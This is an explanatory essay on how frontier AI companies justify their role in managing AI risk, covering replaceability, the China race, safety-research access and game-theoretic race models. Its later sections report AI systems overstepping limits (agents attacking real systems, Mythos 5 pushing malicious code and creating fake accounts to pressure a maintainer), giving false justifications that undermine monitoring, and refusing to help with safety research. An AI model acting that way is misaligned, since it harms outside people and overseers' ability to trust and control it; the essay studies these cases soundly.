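# How frontier AI companies justify their own role in managing AI risk

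## What do frontier AI companies say about their own role?

A frontier AI company trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) are the standard examples. Microsoft, Meta and xAI (founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX) are trying to do much the same. These companies' most capable systems are called frontier models. The term has no fixed technical meaning, because the frontier moves as models improve. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) that a standards body should define it by scores on a set of benchmarks and keep updating the set.

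Several of these companies say openly that they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hassabis instead defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. Superintelligence usually means AI that goes well beyond human ability.

The same companies warn that AI could do enormous harm. Their leaders name fairly similar catastrophic risks, meaning risks of mass casualties, vast economic damage or lasting loss of human control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Hassabis thinks AI already challenges cybersecurity and may soon pose nuclear and biological threats. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI,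 wrote in *Our principles* (2026) of models that might make it easier to create a new pathogen. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

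Much of what the companies do about such dangers is self-regulation, meaning that they write, apply and enforce their own rules. The main instrument is the safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company might test each new model for the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and commit to adding safeguards or holding the model back if it crosses a set threshold. These policies began as voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a company to keep. Anthropic announced an early one in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where it planned to develop models past a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate both the models and their safety. California has since made part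 of this a legal duty. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and sets civil penalties for those that do not.

### The justification from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's case for existing began in an email that Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote, "I think the answer is almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and said it would obviously comply with and "aggressively support all regulation". The exchange is in *OpenAI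 Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles emails from the two men's court case and from OpenAI's own releases.

A month later Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman also proposed holding back a public letter on regulation until the lab was running, then releasing it with a message about the constraints the world needs for safety. Musk replied "Agree on all". OpenAI launched that December.

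OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives influence as the reason to build AGI, instead of citing Google. OpenAI wrote that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address AGI's impact on society effectively, since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Being first to build AGI mattered less. OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI, and it pledged to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did.

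Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, gave a much fuller argument in *Core Views*. It observed that more computation predictably makes models better, and that the computation going into the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. It therefore put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. It also said that nobody knew how to train a very powerful system to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. People may end up like chess novices trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves, which is much harder than the reverse. Competition could make matters worse by leading companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems.

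Anthropic argued that safety research is urgent and has to be done on frontier models, because some dangers may arise only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It concluded that somebody who cares about safety must have such models, which is its justification for being a company rather than an institute. Anthropic conceded that safety-motivated work might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, and called this "a balancing act".

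Anthropic did not claim to know how hard the safety problem is, and it said its role depends on the difficulty. If the problem is easy, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and Anthropic's work matters less. If it is hard but solvable, Anthropic's job is to find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them. If it is essentially unsolvable, nobody should develop very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job is to collect evidence of this and warn others. Anthropic also said that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, so it should assume it may be in the worst case until it has good evidence otherwise.

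In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why, Anthropic described its position as "peculiar" because it develops a technology it considers potentially among the most dangerous in history. It called this "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

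Amodei made the largest claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he argued that Anthropic could make the total risk from AI lower than if the company had never existed. Safe Claude models would not be enough to make this true, because Anthropic also changes what everyone else does. Amodei counted as benefits safety methods that rivals can adopt, practices they feel pressure to match, and risk analyses that improve public oversight. He acknowledged that a company at the front "also accelerates the field", but claimed that the net effect is good for the world.

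### The argument as five premises

In the 2023 forum post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a critic complained that the companies were attempting something they admitted might be fatal without telling the public which special circumstances made it reasonable. The post offered some candidates, among them a less careful rival, competition from China, and the need to experiment on big models. The companies' own statements, taken together, yield a slightly different list:

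1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not this company does. Altman wrote as much in 2015, and Amodei still considers a halt infeasible.
2. The outcome depends on who builds it and how. Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. In his view the danger depends on choices, such as how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.
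3. Reducing the risk takes access and knowledge that builders have. For Anthropic this means experiments on frontier models. OpenAI, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, stresses what it learns from "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive systems and watching how they fare in the real world.
4. A careful leading company makes its rivals more careful, an effect Amodei calls the "race to the top".
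5. The company will hold back when safety requires it, even at a cost to itself. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The first two premises form the replaceability argument, which holds that if this company did not build powerful AI, a less careful one would, so abstaining would not reduce the risk. The third adds a reason for careful people to work at an AI company rather than at a university or a government agency. The fourth extends the benefit from one company's models to the whole industry's. The fifth distinguishes the company from an ordinary competitor in the race.

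All five premises concern risk. The companies also have a simpler reason to build AI. They expect it to do a great deal of good. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he considers losing such benefits a reason not to stop. A company that thought the benefits were large and the dangers small could justify building frontier models without any of the five premises.

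### Taking part and making the rules

Frontier AI companies draw two conclusions from this material, that they should take part in building the technology and that they should set or shape the rules for it. Setting the rules means self-regulation, while shaping them means drafting standards and proposing laws for others to adopt. The five premises mainly concern the first conclusion. Someone can accept it and still reject the second, just as a traveller may be glad that a careful airline flies a route but not want the airline to write the aviation code.

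A company needs a further argument to get from the first conclusion to the second. The usual one is the expertise argument, which holds that developers understand the technology so much better than governments do that outsiders should not set the rules. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, made an early and milder argument of this kind in written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (April 2018). He urged researchers, companies and policy-makers to develop ethical norms together. He argued that this would make regulation easier, because the community would already have settled on conventions that could become "templates for law".

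By 2026 the proposals had become far more concrete. Hassabis wants the United States to set up a standards body like FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, which operates under federal oversight. The body would be funded mostly by the AI industry. It would at first develop its tests in consultation with the companies it tests, and later write its own. Amodei outlined legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself and require companies to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. It would also provide for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) called for shared national and international standards.

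None of these people claims that the companies should decide alone. Altman wrote in *Our principles* that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and "not just" from AI labs, and Hassabis wrote that the economic and philosophical questions "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". Their proposals would bind their own companies. Still, the companies have written the first drafts of the rules, and a good argument for developing frontier AI does not by itself explain why they should do so.

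### How the companies differ

Anthropic argues for having a careful company at the frontier, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on distributing control of the technology widely. Altman describes a choice between a future in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which power is decentralised among people, and in June 2026 OpenAI called the future with broadly distributed power the safer one. Amodei treats competition largely as a source of danger, but Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that it "helps prevent a concentration of power". They also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's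 control of its future.

Google DeepMind justifies its role first by appealing to science. Hassabis writes that he has spent his life working on AGI because he believes it would be one of the most beneficial technologies ever invented, if people build and deploy it responsibly. In Fortune (2024), he and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, described the company's attitude as "both bold and responsible". In his 2026 framework, Hassabis does not claim that Google must build AGI because somebody worse otherwise would, an argument that in 2015 cast Google as the worse developer. He presents the commercial and geopolitical race as a trap for everyone, including his own company. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on a Financial Times interview, reports that his co-founder Shane Legg likewise warned in September 2026 that capability must not run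 ahead of safety, and that Manyika described getting the technology right as the only race Google wants to be in.

Microsoft justifies its role by the purpose of its technology. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, promised a "humanist superintelligence" that would "work for, in service of, people and humanity", as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*. He pairs this promise with safety guardrails. The promise is about Microsoft's own product and includes no claim about what rivals would do in Microsoft's absence.

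Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, called the idea of AI as a huge danger "farfetched" in 2016, in remarks that a journalist sent to Musk's office for comment. He advised people to "choose hope over fear" and said machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up". On that view, the benefits of AI are reason enough for a company to build it. The remarks are ten years old, and Meta has since reorganised its AI research around superintelligence.

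Musk's reply to the same query is the closest thing xAI has to a founding rationale, although he wrote it about OpenAI, seven years before xAI existed. He answered that a powerful technology is a double-edged sword, and that the wise course was to proceed with caution and make sure no single company or person controls AI. That is close to OpenAI's present position and some way from Anthropic's, but he still welcomed Amodei's plan to slow frontier AI development. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that both Musk and Altman responded favourably to the plan within days.

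## Would someone else build it anyway?

According to the replaceability argument, if one company stopped building frontier AI, others would build it anyway. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, its researchers would have offers from rivals within days, other companies would rent its chips, and its customers would switch to another model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the argument bluntly in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, writing that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and computing power.

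A company can argue that someone else would build AI anyway, even if it believes that AI is very dangerous and that its own precautions are inadequate. The argument requires only that, if the company abstained, a somewhat less careful developer would build the same technology almost as soon.

The replacements Amodei has in mind are less careful companies and authoritarian states. If every company in the democratic world stopped, by agreement or by law, he expects that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He thinks AI has too much economic and military value for them to stop, and he sees no way to enforce a deal. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made the government's version of this argument in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. Both remarks are in Axios' *Labs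 are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Careless competitors and China justify different decisions. Careless competitors give Anthropic a reason to stay in the market. China gives the United States a reason to have an AI industry, but it is a weak reason for any one company to exist, because OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of every Chinese developer if Anthropic closed. A company that cites China to justify its own existence also has to argue that it lengthens the American lead or keeps that lead in safer hands. A law that stopped all American companies at once would stop the careless ones too, so of the two arguments, only the one about China counts against such a law.

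### The China argument

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives the fullest statement of this argument. It argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for it. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, to surveil and repress people in Xinjiang, and to hack foreign companies and governments. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance, and powerful AI might remove that limit. To illustrate the military danger, Anthropic uses its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks by itself. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

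Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also says that they take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. This test concerns misuse and is weak evidence about how likely either country's developers are to lose control of a system.

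The paper also argues that a close race between the two countries would pressure companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic therefore wants democracies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese developers from copying American models. In January, Amodei described such a lead as a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully.

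Critics doubt the threat from China. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that authoritarianism describes how a country is run internally, and notes that Amodei himself concedes the Chinese people would suffer most from AI-enabled repression. China's hacking of foreign governments partly answers this, but it does not show what Beijing would do with a decisive lead. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, objects that a general worry about misuse narrowed around 2021 and 2022 into a worry that China might reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages".

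Bessent's remark also leaves open what China would do if the United States slowed down too. A Chinese minister could say the same about the United States. About a week after Bessent's remark, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Washington was open to discussing shared AI risks with China. By November Bessent was promoting a dialogue on superintelligence, and the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An alert channel is much less than a pause, and President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Still, the talks make it harder to treat China's behaviour as fixed.

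### How far behind is China?

Most estimates put Chinese developers somewhat more than half a year behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, placed the model's hacking skills significantly below those of the newest frontier models.

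It is less clear whether the gap is narrowing or widening. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance difference at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying took effect. Both can be right, because when the best models score close to the maximum on a test, a difference of a few percent may take many months to close.

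The seven-month gap measures how closely Chinese developers follow American ones. The replaceability argument depends on whether they would move "nearly as fast" with nobody ahead of them. A cyclist in another rider's slipstream may be two metres behind and still unable to hold that speed alone. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, usually through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

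Anthropic largely agrees. It credits Chinese developers with world-class talent, but says they have stayed close only because they have also distilled American models and evaded the chip controls by smuggling chips and using data centres abroad. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

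This complicates the replaceability argument, because the more Chinese progress depends on American models, the more an American halt would slow China as well. The essay *America First* suggests that coordination among US companies alone might slow the frontier while preserving their lead. It acknowledges that this is speculation and asks for a figure nobody has measured, the proportion of any foreign release that is "downstream of the public capabilities of US models".

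The release dates of two reasoning models are consistent with both sides of this argument. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through problems at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Defenders of the companies will say that a Chinese developer was only four months from building such a model anyway. Critics answer that o1 showed other developers which approach was worth funding, and that without it, a comparable model might have taken much longer.

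A halt would also have to last. Chinese developers could use the first months to catch up with existing American models, and after that they would have to make new advances on their own. They would then be in the lead, though they would probably progress more slowly because they have far fewer chips.

### A worked example

Invented numbers make it easier to see what the argument depends on. Suppose a careless developer carries a 30 percent risk of causing a catastrophe and a careful one carries 15 percent. At first all frontier development is careless, so the risk is 30 percent. Then a careful company enters and takes over a third of it. Assume that only the first developer to reach some dangerous level of capability matters, and that each developer's share of the work is its chance of being first. The total risk is now

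(2/3 × 30%) + (1/3 × 15%) = 25%.

The careful company has removed five percentage points of risk. It has also brought money, talent and competition into the field, which may lead other companies to rush. If their rushing adds more than five points to the risk everyone faces, the world would have been safer without the careful company.

In general, let R be the careless developer's risk, r the careful one's, d the share of frontier development that the careful company takes over, and a the risk that its entry adds by speeding up the race. Entry lowers the total risk only if

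a < d × (R − r).

The result is quite sensitive to the careful company's own risk. If that risk is 25 percent instead of 15, the most the company can add without a net increase in risk falls from 5 points to about 1.7.

The calculation so far assumes that careful development replaces careless development one for one. If the new company instead displaces nobody, the careless developer carries on as before, and there are now two systems that could each cause a catastrophe. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.70 × 0.85, or 59.5 percent, so the total risk rises from 30 percent to 40.5 percent. To reduce the total risk, the careful company would have to bring its rival's risk down from 30 percent to below about 17.6 percent. The calculation doesn't show whether careful companies have that much influence.

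Real risks are probably not independent. The companies use similar methods, so a flaw that makes one company's model dangerous may well be in the others too. This makes the total lower than 40.5 percent. At the extreme, if the new, careful company could fail only when the careless one also fails, the total stays at 30 percent.

Nobody has measured R, r, d or a. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, Axios reported. That is an expert's guess about the total risk, while the formula depends on the difference between one company and another. Some evidence suggests the difference is modest among the leading American companies. After OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, Amodei acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry,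 including at Anthropic. He urged every frontier company to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

The share d is hard even to define. It can't be based on revenue, because in a market growing this quickly a new company can win many customers without taking any from its rivals.

As for a, Anthropic concedes that it has sped up the field, but gives no figure. A participant in the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* estimated a roughly 30 percent chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about a demo of Claude, which Anthropic was holding back from release at the time. An outsider's guess is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, and through it a company can speed up a race with a product it never puts on sale.

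In September, Amodei himself wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. On that view, a company that brought those levels closer by a few months would have taken away valuable time for reducing the risk.

### The race as a game

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a small mathematical model of this kind of competition. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so a level of 0.4 means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

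Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team does not mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams (e), up to a maximum of 1. If it went higher, the runner-up would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake. When e is 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, which leaves a four in five chance of disaster. Halving e doubles the leader's safety level to 0.4.

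Amodei's idea of a buffer fits this model well, since a longer lead allows for more safety. But enmity, e, is just as important, and it is close to 1 for a government that thinks nothing else matters if China pulls ahead.

In the model, new entrants raise the risk of disaster by narrowing the lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average lead with two teams is a third, which gives a 67 percent risk of disaster. A third team cuts the average lead to a quarter and raises the risk to 75 percent. The newcomer does not have to be reckless, because all the teams have the same values and cut corners when a rival is close behind. Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. AI companies share some of this information by publishing benchmark scores with almost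 every major release.

Defenders of the companies can fairly reply that the model leaves out what they say they contribute, a developer that cares more about safety than the others do. The model also has a single winner, whereas several companies now release comparable systems within months of each other. And it treats safety purely as a cost, though customers will pay for an AI system that reliably does what they ask. But I don't think these objections answer the point about entry, that the rivals a company describes as less careful may be so partly because that company entered the race.

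### The moral version

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated the moral problem with a story. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such research, but if he declines, the job will go to another man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Anyone who judges acts purely by their results has to tell George to take the job. Williams thought this wrongly ignored that George would be spending his life on a project he abhors.

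Jonathan Glover examined the same kind of excuse two years later in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He was sympathetic to judging acts by their results, and much of his discussion concerns results that the excuse overlooks, such as the example a refusal sets for others. He also showed how the excuse goes wrong when many people use it at once. Suppose a hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each plainly harms someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that we have to count tiny shares of a harm as harms. An AI company that has brought a dangerous technology forward by only a few weeks is like a bandit who takes one bean from every bowl.

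Glover also considered a stricter principle from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that even if a person cannot keep a lie out of the world, they can refuse to be the one who brings it in. Some critics of the AI companies argue similarly that if several people are planning to murder Bob, that does not permit you to murder him first by a method slightly less likely to succeed.

Defenders prefer to compare the company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. They argue that a surgeon who refused would avoid blame but let the patient die. If the worked example were right, a company that refused to build the technology would keep its conscience clear by exposing other people to five more percentage points of catastrophic risk, which is an enormous increase. The comparison works only if someone else really will build the technology, because otherwise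 the patient isn't dying. It also leaves out the consent that surgeons ask for before they operate.

People inside the companies face George's choice too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI, according to Axios. Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but that he believed the company was trying its best.

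### Does the argument make itself true?

OpenAI began partly as an alternative to Google, and people from OpenAI later started Anthropic and xAI. Each new company gave the others another competitor to cite. Critics conclude that the replaceability argument is self-fulfilling, because each company that keeps building AI on the grounds that its competitors won't stop gives them the same reason to continue.

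AI researcher David Krueger made a related criticism in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca. He said the companies' chief executives are desperate for something to step in and defuse the race, but wrongly believe that nothing can. He argued that computer chips offer a way to do it, because frontier AI needs giant stocks of them, as well as a great deal of energy. If nobody in the world could get these, he argued, the race would not continue at anything like its present pace.

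In January, Amodei called substantial slowing untenable, but in September he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI capabilities improve. He still opposes a halt, and most of his plan depends on companies and governments acting together. Even so, the change shows that an industry leader may adopt a policy within months of considering it impossible.

Some safety advocates want a leading company to shut down publicly. It would announce that its product might end the human race, that nobody knows how to make the product safe, and that the company does not want to be responsible. They argue that governments could hardly ignore a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars closing for that reason. Staff at rival companies might have doubts, and companies that say they would slow down if others did would have an example to follow. In a milder version, the company stops developing new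 models and spends its remaining money on safety research and on getting others to agree to stop.

The companies reply that shutting down would mainly remove a careful developer. According to an account from Fudan University, Anthropic has proposed that leading developers slow or pause together, but thinks a pause by only one would accomplish much less. A company that closed would also lose its safety research on new models, and probably much of its influence on governments. Many people might not believe its explanation, and might see a loss-making business with an elaborate excuse for running out of money. Proponents of a shutdown would welcome one from any frontier company, but a sceptic has objected that only OpenAI or Anthropic is prominent enough for the public and policymakers to notice.

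In the worked example, closing the careful company adds back five points of risk, minus whatever the company had been adding by speeding up the race. If it had been adding two points, its announcement would have to cut the remaining companies' risk by more than three points for closing to reduce the total risk. We have no precedent for estimating that effect. OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier development after its agents compromised the AI company Hugging Face, but a company that intends to resume sends a much weaker signal than one that closes for good.

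## Does reducing the risks require being the one who builds the models?

Someone who believes that powerful AI is coming anyway could still study its dangers at a university, a charity or a government agency, without building it. The companies' main reply is that work on AI safety needs the most capable models, and therefore needs companies that build them (the access argument). OpenAI adds that society learns to live with AI by using it, so somebody has to release it in manageable steps. Both are arguments for taking part in AI development, while the expertise argument, that governments know too little to set the rules, is about who should govern it.

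### The access argument

Anthropic made the fullest case for working at the frontier in *Core Views*, its 2023 statement of strategy. It argued that some dangers may arise only in models near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also argued that researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow, because the models they worry about most do not exist yet. Finally, it expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models would produce compelling evidence of it.

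Debate is an example of a method that needs a capable model. Two copies of an AI system argue about a question, each criticising the other's reasoning, and a human judges which is right. Researchers need a model that argues well to test whether this works.

Anthropic also thinks that people who reason about AI from theory alone will worry about problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. For example, theorists long assumed that neural networks might fail to learn because training would get stuck in poor solutions. But the field did not foresee adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

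All of this supports having access to large models. In a footnote, Anthropic gave its reasons for also building them. It said that using a model through an API, which lets customers send requests and receive answers, is not enough. Researchers also need to examine the model's inner workings (interpretability) and train it further, so Anthropic said it had to develop AI systems internally. In the main text, it added that research alone would not be enough either, and that somebody also has to build an organisation that can quickly put new safety research into real systems.

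The footnote was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can look inside it and retrain it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government, found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Outsiders can therefore do everything in the footnote to a model that would have been near the frontier half a year earlier, at least in hacking.

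*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) suggested that universities might be particularly well suited to interpretability research, because improving the techniques does not require the largest models. Some of Anthropic's researchers made early progress in the field with vision models before joining the company, which then extended the approach to small language models. *Core Views* also describes a plan to train traits such as deception into models too small to be dangerous. It rules out doing the same to models that could cause serious harm, so this research has to stay away from the frontier.

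### Bacteria and gold mines

In September 2026 Amodei added that slowing AI down in 2023 made little sense because developers would have had little to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world, he wrote, and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared working on their alignment to trying to study human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

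This fits awkwardly with what Anthropic did at the time. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public, which would be an odd choice if researchers could learn little from it. In *Core Views*, Anthropic also credited the safety methods it was developing in 2023 to earlier work on training models from human feedback.

Amodei could answer that some experiments on a weak model are worth doing, but that doing more of them doesn't justify delaying a whole industry. That seems fair. His criteria also give the claim some substance, since today's models plainly can act as agents and carry out cyberattacks. Still, if models become informative only when they become capable of doing harm, the most useful safety research will always start late. Amodei uses this as a reason to slow down now, and it is a good one, but it is a weaker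 justification for how fast the companies reached this point.

Critics of *Core Views* argued from the same facts that a developer that expects each larger model to surprise it should work out why the last one did before training the next. They wanted somebody to explain how new abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and to show that they could control existing systems, before anyone scaled up further. Their proposal also requires access to large models, but only to ones that already exist.

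### What access did recent findings need?

Six safety findings from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of how much depends on being the builder.

Nobody could have investigated Claude's security incidents this thoroughly without Anthropic's internal records, but Anthropic found one of the incidents because it was preparing to share records with an outside evaluator. By 30 July 2026 it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, which the search had missed. Staff found it in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates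 AI systems. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe.

Outsiders made three of the findings using access that a company had granted on special terms. In November 2025, AISI described alignment tests on several Claude models, including a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. The testers had the models act as coding assistants inside an AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but the early version of Opus 4.5 and another model, Sonnet 4.5, frequently refused to help with safety research.

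In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model's cyber safeguards were off and it had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, which AISI (2026) described in October, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

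AISI then rebuilt the situation in simulation to find out why the model had done this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. The researchers warned that such false justifications could make it harder to monitor models by reading their reasoning.

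The last of the three, from December, is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It reports that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, a model had beaten an AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. Zero Energy had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a route in. It was still easier than a real target in some ways, because nobody was actively defending it and a setup error gave the models extra initial access.

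Researchers can work on open-weight models without asking anyone for permission. AISI did so when it measured the four-to-seven-month gap, although it also needed closed models for comparison. In an October 2026 study, AISI tested whether developers can make protein models safer by leaving dangerous material out of their training data. It found the filtering effective and selective, but the effect may not last if someone trains the model further.

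Five of the six findings come from a single government institute, so the proportions mean little. A list drawn from the companies' own publications would include more experiments on the insides of unreleased models. But none of the six findings required the researchers to have built the model themselves, although four required the builder's files or permission.

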